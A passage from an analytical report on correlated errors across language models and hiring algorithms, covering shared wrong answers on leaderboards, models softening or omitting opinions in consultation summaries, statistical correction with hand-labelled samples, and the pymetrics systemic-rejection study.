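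These services predate the use of LLMs for such work. The study couldn't establish why they failed together because, as Toups explains in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the team knew nothing about the services' training data or models.

### More than 350 language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs.

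| | HELM | Hugging Face | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 | 20 |
| Material | 14,042 questions with four options | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% | Not applicable |
| The same, if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% | Not applicable |

If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose among the wrong answers at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. On HELM, models that were both wrong picked the same answer 60% of the time. This measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. The résumé ratings have no wrong options, so Kim and colleagues subtracted a person's rating from each model's and correlated the differences. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

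Coming from the same company made little difference to whether two models shared mistakes. On HELM, when both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. On Hugging Face the gap was seven points, and a shared base architecture (the underlying design) added another eight. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM, where agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

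One possible reason that better models share more of their mistakes is that they make fewer random ones. Suppose an exam has 90 ordinary questions and ten trick questions, all with four options, and every model chooses the same wrong option on the trick questions. Two weak models each get a third of the ordinary questions wrong, independently and at random. They are both wrong on ten ordinary questions and choose the same wrong option on about three of them. Including the trick questions, they agree on about 13 of 20 joint errors, or 67%. Two strong models each get only a tenth of the ordinary questions wrong. They are both wrong on about one of these and on all ten trick questions, and they agree on about 94% of their joint errors. However, they make only about ten identical mistakes, compared with the weak models' 13, so a higher correlation doesn't have to mean that more people are misread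 by every organization they deal with.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to pick the wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Developers may also be converging on the same data and methods. The leaderboards don't show how much each of these contributes to the models' shared mistakes.

Shared errors can also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. This result supports the peer reviewer's worry about using GPT-4o-mini to check other models' review summaries.

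In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different LLMs, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may not have suited the job. Considerably more got none when every firm used the same model. Whether the firms' different models came from one company or several made only a small difference by comparison.

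### Hard items and shared weaknesses

Models may also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Suppose two models read 1,000 comments. Each misreads 5% of the 800 plain ones and 30% of the 200 that are sarcastic or garbled, and within each group their errors are independent. Each model then misreads 40 plain comments and 60 difficult ones, which is 10% overall. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 comments, both models would misread about ten of the same comments (0.1² × 1,000). Instead, they both misread about two plain comments (0.05² × 800) and 18 difficult ones (0.3² × 200), or 20 in total. The extra joint errors arise only because some comments are harder than others.

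Nikhil Garg, who worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, later examined this objection with two co-authors in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. After they accounted for question difficulty, the correlations between models shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

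However, the method infers how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, their mistakes seemed almost unrelated, because the method counted any question they all failed as hard. The correlation reappeared once the team added other developers' models, which got some of those questions right. The team also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that the Hugging Face models do share some errors, because the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at. They couldn't tell whether the HELM models were independent or all alike in a way the data couldn't reveal.

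Toups and colleagues had tried a version of the same explanation. To explain the commercial services' joint failures by difficulty alone, they had to assume that about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which they considered extreme. All three services failed together more often on photographs that human labellers disagreed about, but they also did so on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

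The right baseline depends on the question. Researchers need to account for how difficult each comment is before they attribute shared errors to shared training. But the woman with arthritis wants to know whether the next organization will understand her, so the unadjusted overlap in errors is more useful to her. Her complaint may also be difficult only for LLMs. A disability adviser would probably understand it at once, but an analysis that measures difficulty by models' errors would treat the models' shared weakness as a property of her complaint.

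### Models that disagree can still share errors

Other researchers worry that leading models disagree too much. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Even pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on one test and 17–32% on the other.

This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues. For example, suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. They are both wrong on 20 questions, with the same wrong answer on 12 of those, and each is wrong alone on another ten. They disagree on 28 questions, the 20 that only one of them gets wrong and the eight where they give different wrong answers, which is well within the range that Yang and Wang found. But they are both wrong on 20 questions, where independent errors would produce only nine, and they agree on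 60% of their joint errors, like the average pair on HELM.

Yang and Wang's reanalysis of a school trial seems to show both effects. The original study, which used human graders to score essays by American pupils, found that a set of lessons improved the pupils' writing, with an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight LLMs grade the same essays. Their scores gave effect sizes from 0.19 to 0.35, so the choice of model could nearly double the apparent benefit. All eight estimates were lower than the human one. If the human grades were right, averaging the eight models would still have understated the benefit.

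In a second reanalysis, changing the model could reverse the conclusion. Human coders had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Eight LLMs labelled the same news fragments, and two of them produced the opposite result. One of these two labelled half the fragments differently from a model that supported the original finding. A ministry that changed AI suppliers could therefore see a trend caused only by the switch, as could an employer after an update to Viva Glint.

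### Texts closer to opinions

Political texts resemble consultation responses more than exam questions do. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measures the overlap between two models' errors by dividing the number of texts that both misclassify by the number that at least one misclassifies. In one task, pairs of LLMs had an average overlap of 0.52. At that rate, two models that each misclassified 100 of 1,000 texts would share about 68 errors, compared with ten by chance. RoBERTa, the small model that Bommasani and colleagues had used, overlapped much less with the LLMs, at 0.24 in one task and 0.27 in another. A different kind of software may therefore add more variety than a second LLM, so the clustering step that the Department for Transport dropped looks more valuable.

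Shared instructions can also lead different models to make the same mistakes. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which models from two families, Llama and Gemma, sorted documents using the same codebook, a list of categories with definitions. The models misclassified many of the same documents, which would be consistent with the codebook, or something else they shared, causing some of the errors. An organization that switches models but keeps its codebook may therefore continue to see some of the same errors.

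Models and people struggle with many of the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes replications of 14 political science papers with 13 LLMs and three doctoral students. Recent LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the students. Some apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous texts. Clearer coding rules reduced disagreement among both the students and the more capable models.

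These studies gave the models a fixed set of labels, and the results may differ when models have to find themes from scratch. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on science questions in two formats. In multiple choice, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that no model got right. With enough models and only a few options, at least one model will choose correctly by luck. Luck can also help somewhat in theme mapping, but it helps much less when a model has to name the themes itself.

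### Where shared errors may come from

Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure exaggerates how alike they were, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened and two people guessed independently at random, typically 20 points away from 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

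Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models'. But the crowd was also moving towards the correct answers, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that errors don't spread. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them, so the result may not apply to an official who sees Consult's themes already ticked.

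Even before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five topics correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). Spiro concludes that the models inherited these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to confirm this, but if Spiro is right, other developers' models trained on the same writing probably inherited them too.

Training more models cannot remove every shared error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* separates errors caused by random choices during training from those caused by gaps in the data. A developer can reduce shared errors of the first kind by training several versions with different random choices, since they will rarely all fail the same person. Gaps in the data are harder to fix. If one training example in 1,000 comes from somebody with painful hands, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on that sample may fail these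 people. The developer would need about 4,600 examples to reduce the chance of having none to 1%.

Training models on separate data can make their failures independent. So can splitting one dataset among them, though each model then has less to learn from. The proofs of this concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, while LLMs train on far more text.

### What another supplier adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models fail together. If their error rates are p and q and the correlation between their errors is r, then

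share that both get wrong = pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

One study tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using 15 models from five families. With one method of reading each model's judgement from its internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

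The table applies the formula to a ministry and a shop that receive the same 1,000 comments. The ministry's model misreads 10% of them. The error rates are invented, and the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 may not hold for comments.

| The shop's model | Its error rate | Correlation with the ministry's errors | Comments that both misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Another from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
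| One from a different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| A less accurate one from a different family | 15% | 0.26 | 43 |
| A more accurate one from the same family | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |

Most of the reduction in shared mistakes comes from switching to any different model. Choosing one from a different family helps a little more, but that benefit disappears if the new model is slightly less accurate, and a more accurate model from the original family does better still. A buyer who wants variety should therefore test candidates on its own comments and compare their mistakes, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to how much those mistakes will overlap.

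If the ministry switches to an equally good model that the shop doesn't use, its own accuracy stays the same. The people who write in benefit, because when one organization misunderstands them, another may not. To benefit directly, the ministry would have to run two models and have staff check the comments on which they differ. In the table's third row, if the models only decide whether each comment mentions a theme, they would differ on about 134 of the 1,000 comments. Checking those would reveal 67 of the first model's 100 mistakes. The other 33 would stay hidden because both models made them.

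*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate on legal questions (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct answer often lost the vote.

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless argue that organizations could all share one ensemble and do at least as well as if each used a different model. In the hiring simulations they discuss, a shared ensemble performed best, separate models came close behind, and a single shared model was further back. An ensemble can combine information from the separate models, and in principle it can reproduce the decisions they would have made separately.

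For comments, the case for an ensemble depends on how it combines the models' answers. Suppose five independent models each misread 10% of people, and all five organizations adopt the majority verdict. The average number of misreadings per person falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. But all five organizations now misread the same 8,560 or so people in a million, compared with ten if each used its own model. If the ensemble instead recorded a theme whenever any model found it, it would miss a complaint about time limits only when all five models missed it, though staff would have many more wrongly recorded themes to check.

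## Experiments on what models soften or leave out

Recording every theme that at least one model finds still leaves out those that all the models miss. Adding another model doesn't help if it misses the same themes or also classifies angry comments as mild. The direction of the models' errors therefore matters, as well as how often they coincide.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a ministry's consultation, 600 of them oppose the proposal, and the software misreads 50 answers. If it counts 25 opponents as supporters and 25 supporters as opponents, the chart still shows 60% opposed. If it counts 50 opponents as neutral, the chart shows 55%. A second ministry could get the same 55% by misreading entirely different people.

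### Strong opinions that become neutral

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested whether models' errors lean in a particular direction. Three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model did all six tasks under four sets of instructions, for 72 tests in total. One set only described the task. The others told the model that it was an assistant committed to safety and fairness, that it was a text-classification function without opinions, or that it should reason briefly before answering.

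According to the human labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets about abortion opposed it, 16.4% favoured it and 16.1% took no side. The table shows the share that each model labelled as opposed.

| Instructions | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Text-classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

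Every figure is 14 to 43 percentage points too low, and in 11 of the 12 cases a two-thirds majority becomes less than half. The models classified most of the missing opponents as neutral. With the plain instructions, Mistral and Qwen2.5 gave the same wrong figure, although different companies developed them, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

Kotte suspects the models avoid labels that seem socially undesirable, perhaps because developers train them to be agreeable. The experiment can't confirm this, since the models differ in many ways besides that training. The safety instructions lowered the figure for two models and raised it slightly for the third.

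Some models may miss opinions that people express indirectly. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had models label remarks about migrants as showing solidarity, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. Most of the models, including strong ones such as GPT-5, chose "neither" more often than people did, frequently because they overlooked a mild or indirect opinion. The models also often gave a one-sided label to remarks that annotators considered mixed. When the other annotators considered a remark mixed, a human annotator agreed 42% of the time and GPT-5 only 27%.

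The abortion result comes from one topic, one website and three models that are small and old by current standards, so the distortion in a tool like Consult is probably much smaller. In the food-benefit experiment, the models matched human stance labels more than 92% of the time. If a model gets 7% of stances wrong, it can't change any side's share by more than seven percentage points. Errors of that size could still change a close result, and an accuracy score doesn't show whether they favor one side.

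### Errors that cancel out

Hate speech produced a different pattern. People had labelled 43% of the 500 tweets in this task as hateful.

| Model, with plain instructions | Hateful tweets it missed | Other tweets it labelled hateful | Its estimate of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's total is exactly right because it wrongly flagged as many tweets as it missed. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets, which made up 43% of the sample, and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. Each error amounts to 13.6% of all tweets. Anyone who checked only the total would not have noticed that the model missed almost a third of the hateful tweets.

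A model's tendency to miss or wrongly apply one label is also a poor guide to its tendency on another. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen2.5 missed 31% and 26% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 17% and 18% of the rest. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets.

Institutions that compare results can discover the hate-speech errors more easily than the abortion errors. If one platform used Zephyr and another used Mistral, they would report 43% and 75% for the same tweets, and somebody would probably ask why. The abortion results would be less likely to raise questions, because all three models put opponents in the minority.

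### Whose opinions reach the summary

A summary can also leave an opinion out altogether. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans for their views on ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five models wrote 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary for how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The team trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), but better than those of the LLMs the team tried as judges.

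To examine minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on American tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. These gaps are roughly two thirds and one sixth of a point on the original five-point rating scale.

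A broader test covered all ten questions and used software to pick out the unusual opinions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. If these scores are right, people with unusual views would have gained almost nothing from switching to another of the 18 models.

However, the same small model scored all the summaries. If it gives low scores to unusually worded opinions, the gap would look similar whichever LLM wrote the summary. Some gap is also unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include them all and should give common views more space. The study had no human-written summaries to show how large a reasonable gap would be.

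Zhu and colleagues also name sensitivity to the order of opinions as a weakness of the models, but when they tested two models, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect. Order mattered more in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). Five models summarized 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. A summary therefore scored badly if it left speakers out or credited their arguments to someone else.

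Anthropic's two Claude models covered early speakers best. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, covered the last speakers best and left out many in the middle entirely. Speaker order affected GPT-5 least. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of order, but having them summarize each speech separately before combining the results did. The Department for Transport's tool shuffles responses between passes to address the same problem.

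Summarizing in steps did not remove differences between groups of speakers. People who spoke languages with less text online fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. The translators may therefore have lost some of the content before any model read it. The software that compared speeches across languages may also be less reliable for smaller languages, and the sample contained few speeches in them.

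The Claude models' summaries also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mostly because they omitted less of what those parties' members said. Phi-4's summaries showed the same pattern once the step-by-step method had reduced the number of speakers they left out. Cunningham and colleagues could not have found this bias by testing Phi-4 with its original instructions, because the omission of so many speakers hid it.

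Other differences between groups seem to depend on the model. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models' errors in labelling interviews were related to interviewees' characteristics, but the pattern was not consistent across models. If errors vary this way, using different models would spread them among different groups.

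One such difference appeared in the German debates, where Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 overcounted anti-solidarity among Green and Left politicians, largely because they attributed hostile views of migrants to speakers who had described those views in order to criticize them. From 2015 onward, this mistake accounted for about 8% of the anti-solidarity labels that Kostikova and colleagues checked. Similarly, someone who complains to a ministry that "your helpline told me disabled people should just phone" could appear in the ministry's chart as a supporter of phone-only service.

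### Ten themes instead of nineteen

Even when a model interprets every comment correctly, it may group them too broadly. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) tested a small Mistral model on five Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. The model gave each passage one or more short labels, called codes, then grouped the codes into themes. One experienced researcher did the same by hand.

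| | Researcher | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 19 | 10 |
| Average number of codes per theme | 20.8 | 46.7 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Largest theme's share of all codes | 14% | 32% |

Jeldtoft and Yousef caution that their procedure may have caused the difference. The model created its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes. It then took the remaining codes one at a time and assigned each to an existing theme if one seemed to fit. It looked for new themes only when 20 codes had failed to fit.

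Such a procedure could easily absorb a rare complaint into a broader theme. Suppose a consultation also produces 467 codes, and five of them concern time limits on web forms. There is an 88% chance that none of the five is among the first 12. By the time the model reaches them, it may already have a theme called "technical problems" that fits them well enough.

The comparison is weak evidence about models in general because it involves one small model and one researcher. Another researcher might have found 12 themes or 25. Nobody independently assessed whether the model's themes were worse. In the food-benefit experiment, one model produced 237 themes when it could name them freely, so models don't always produce a short list.

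The German study fixed its categories in advance, so it offers some evidence that merging can happen without this procedure. Two of the categories were group-based solidarity, which means supporting migrants because they belong to the community, and compassionate solidarity, which means supporting them because they are in need. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B labelled 32% of the compassionate remarks as group-based. Models also tended to put the rarer kinds of anti-solidarity into the group-based category, and they seldom used the separate categories for those kinds correctly.

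### How institutions could come to notice the same things

If software both softens and merges what people say, separate institutions could end up with similar lists of moderate, common concerns. The woman with arthritis objected to time limits. The software could soften her objection into a request for more time, then merge it with complaints about broken links under "technical problems". The same could happen to a rare objection about pensions or pay, and each institution's list would still look reasonable.

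The experiments support individual steps in this argument, using different material and different models. The evidence is strongest that models omit unusual opinions, since all 18 LLMs in that study showed similar gaps. The evidence that models soften what people say is narrower, and the evidence that they merge themes more than people do is weaker still. None of these studies followed the same concern through several institutions' tools, so we can only infer that the institutions' attention would converge.

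A shared tendency can matter even if the institutions' decisions are otherwise independent. Suppose ten institutions receive the same rare complaint, and each normally has a 20% chance of listing it as a theme. The table shows what happens if software halves that chance, and what happens if all ten make identical decisions.

| Chance that each institution lists the complaint | How their decisions are related | Chance that at least one lists it |
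|---|---|---|
| 20% | Independent | 89% |
| 10% | Independent | 65% |
| 20% | Identical | 20% |
| 10% | Identical | 10% |

When decisions are independent, the common tendency raises the chance that nobody notices from 11% to 35%. Identical decisions raise it much more. Using different models would help with identical decisions, but not with the common tendency if all the available models have it.

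Institutions' lists may also be similar for better reasons. People often raise the same issues with several organizations, and human analysts favour common points too. A fixed topic list, like Viva Glint's, can make reports alike without any softening. The Department for Transport's search for "golden insights" tends to make them differ. To measure the last step, researchers could insert rare complaints into a set of comments, give the same set to several institutions' tools and to separate human teams, and compare which complaints each reported.

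A model might also soften a comment before it is sent. Some people already use models to write or edit what they send, as employees can with Copilot in Viva Glint. If the first model toned down one in ten strong complaints, and the model reading them softened one in ten of the rest, 19% would lose some of their force. People checking the second model's output against the edited text would find only about half of these cases, because they wouldn't see the original wording.

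### Correcting a total with a hand-labelled sample

Organizations can correct a distorted total without finding a better model. Staff label a random sample of comments by hand, compare their labels with the model's, and use the difference to adjust the total.

In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 of 5,000 German speeches, or 20%, as showing anti-solidarity. People then label a random sample of 250 without seeing the model's labels. They find 20 anti-solidarity speeches that the model missed and reject five that it had marked, so the model undercounted by 15 in the sample. The sample is one twentieth of the collection, so the correction adds 15 × 20 = 300 speeches, for a corrected total of 1,300, or 26%.

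Kostikova and colleagues use a formula that does this speech by speech. A speech outside the sample keeps its predicted label. For a speech in the sample,

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of being in the sample.

In the simplest version, the prediction is the model's own label, 1 for anti-solidarity and 0 for anything else. The chance of being in the sample is 0.05.

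| Who labelled the speech anti-solidarity | Speeches | Corrected value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model; outside the sample | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| The model and people; in the sample | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Only the model; in the sample | 5 | 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = −19 | −95 |
| Only people; in the sample | 20 | 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ 0.05 = 20 | 400 |
| Nobody | 3,980 | 0 | 0 |
| All speeches | 5,000 | | 1,300 |

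A value of −19 means nothing for a single speech, but the sum of the values is a sound estimate of the count people would have reached if they had labelled all 5,000 speeches. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The 250 human labels alone would also give 26%, but with a margin of more than five points, so the model's labels still make the estimate more precise.

The German study's full method applies the formula to a better prediction. It combines the votes of three open models, using a regression to estimate, for each decade, how people would have labelled a speech that received those votes. To test the method, Kostikova and colleagues took 2,184 remarks that people had already labelled, hid about 80% of the labels and tried to recover each decade's shares from the rest. They repeated the test with 300 different samples. The table gives the typical error in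 a decade's share, in percentage points.

| Label | Three models, uncorrected | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither solidarity nor anti-solidarity | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Group-based solidarity | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Compassionate solidarity | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Mixed | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The correction also changed the historical conclusion. The uncorrected labels overstated the role of belonging, whereas the corrected ones, like the human labels, showed need as the main reason for solidarity. But the correction made the estimated share of mixed remarks slightly less accurate, because the models had already estimated it well and the small sample added random error. The team then used all 2,184 human labels, roughly one for every 29 remarks, to correct the labels for about 63,000 remarks.

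The sample has to be separate from the examples used to develop the instructions. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that the model will otherwise seem more accurate than it is. The correction would then also be too small. They advise researchers who want to compare groups to include enough texts from each group in the sample.

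A small sample can reveal only large errors. Kotte suggests labelling 50 to 100 texts before relying on a model. If people and the model disagreed on 30 of 100 randomly chosen texts, the estimate of the model's bias would have a margin of error of about ten points. A sample of that size could detect the 24-point error that Mistral and Qwen2.5 made on abortion, but not a five-point error that could reverse a close result.

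Correction could also make agreement between institutions more meaningful. Averaging figures from 100 organizations can't remove a bias they all share. But if each organization corrects its figure with its own random sample, the remaining errors are independent and mostly cancel out in the average. If each corrected figure is typically off by two points, the average would typically be off by only 0.2 points.

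This correction works only if the people labelling the samples don't share a misreading, because it brings a total closer to the one they would have produced. Labellers can also disagree with each other. In the German study, agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.62 for the broad labels in the first batch of remarks to 0.37 for the detailed labels in the second, which covered older debates. If an organization's analysts would also have filed the woman's comment under "technical problems", the corrected total will repeat their mistake.

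### Themes that the correction can't restore

Correcting the total doesn't correct the labels on individual comments. The organization may learn that it has undercounted complaints about accessibility by 300 without learning which 300 people made them. To reply to those people or look at what they have in common, it still has to find their comments.

The method also can't correct for a label that isn't on the list of themes. If "time limits" is missing, the model produces no count to adjust, and staff who label the sample from the same list won't produce one either. They may all agree that the woman's comment belongs under "technical problems". That theme's total could then be exactly right, but the chart still wouldn't show that the form excluded anybody.

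Staff could instead write down any point that the list doesn't cover. This would catch common omissions but, as with the Department for Transport's reviews, a sample of a few hundred comments would probably miss a point raised by one person in 1,000. Even if the sample includes such a comment, the reader has to recognize it as a separate point. Someone who advises disabled people might do so at once. An organization worried about missing themes may therefore learn more by asking such a person to read some comments without a list than by having its own staff label a larger sample.

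## Hiring tests shared by 156 employers

Someone who reads the comments sent to one organization may find a point that its software lost, but can't tell from them whether the next organization's software lost it too. No study of comments seems to have followed the same people from one organization to another. Job applicants could be followed this way because pymetrics, a supplier of hiring tests, kept one record for each applicant across all its customers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications assessed by pymetrics, which 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

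The tests are online games, and the models that score them are not language models. The study can therefore show how systemic rejection arises and how to measure it, but not how often software misreads a comment.

### From a game to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job there and contrasts them with random profiles from its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, the model recommends 58.2% of applicants. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rarely look at anyone the model didn't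 recommend.

If someone applies to another pymetrics customer within 330 days, pymetrics reuses their earlier game results. Suppose the woman with arthritis does badly in a timed game because her hands hurt. Every pymetrics customer she applied to in that period would assess her using the same poor result. Comments don't have this source of shared error, because she writes a new one each time. But each pymetrics customer gets a model trained on its own staff, while organizations that buy comment-reading software often share a single model. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

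Some employers shared the scoring model as well as the games. The study found 42 models used by more than one employer, connecting 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair would get the same score twice, probably without knowing it. But very few applicants did this, and the main results concern people assessed by different models.

### Turned down for every position

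The study counts a person as systemically rejected if no model recommended them for any position they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% from all ten. These estimates are rough because some positions are much harder to get than others. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the rate of systemic rejection was higher than that baseline at every number of applications.

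The result for four applications is more reliable than the result for ten because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% in that group represents about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

To see whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The economists had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. A rejection here means the company didn't contact the applicant.

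| Number of applications | Rejected every time, if companies decide independently | Rejected every time, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates fall on both sides of the rates expected if decisions were independent, and the difference is not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to hiring through a single supplier.

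The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some would do badly with any assessor. If employers decided independently, but half of all applicants had a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half had a 64% chance, the average rejection rate would be 42%. Then 8.5% of people would be rejected from all four positions, close to the 10% in the pymetrics data, even without a shared supplier. The same assumption gives only 0.6% for ten positions, far below 4%, though people who apply to ten positions through one supplier may be unusual. Reusing game results must link the scores to some extent, but the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say how much of the excess comes from the sharing.

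### Running 939 people through 495 models

Applicants who fail everywhere may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because a model always produces the same output for the same game results. They had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with all 495 applicable models, and the scoring worked for 939 applicants.

The least successful of the 939 people was recommended by 52 models, or 11% of the total. So no one was shut out completely, even though the models came from one supplier and used largely the same games. But if the least successful person chose positions at random, they would have about a one in three chance of failing at ten in a row, and a 6% chance of failing at 25.

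People don't apply for jobs at random, so the researchers also limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. This still left each person with an average of 145 models, compared with 1.23 in reality, and the researchers drew positions from this wider set. The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with ten if the models had been independent. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the exact number is somewhat uncertain. A recommendation also only means that a recruiter sees the application.

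A supplier of comment-reading software could run a similar test by putting one set of comments through every customer's settings. This would show how often the same comments are misread for multiple customers, without anyone having to track a person across organizations such as a ministry and a shop.

### Audits that look at one tool

American regulators use a rule of thumb to detect possible discrimination in hiring. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

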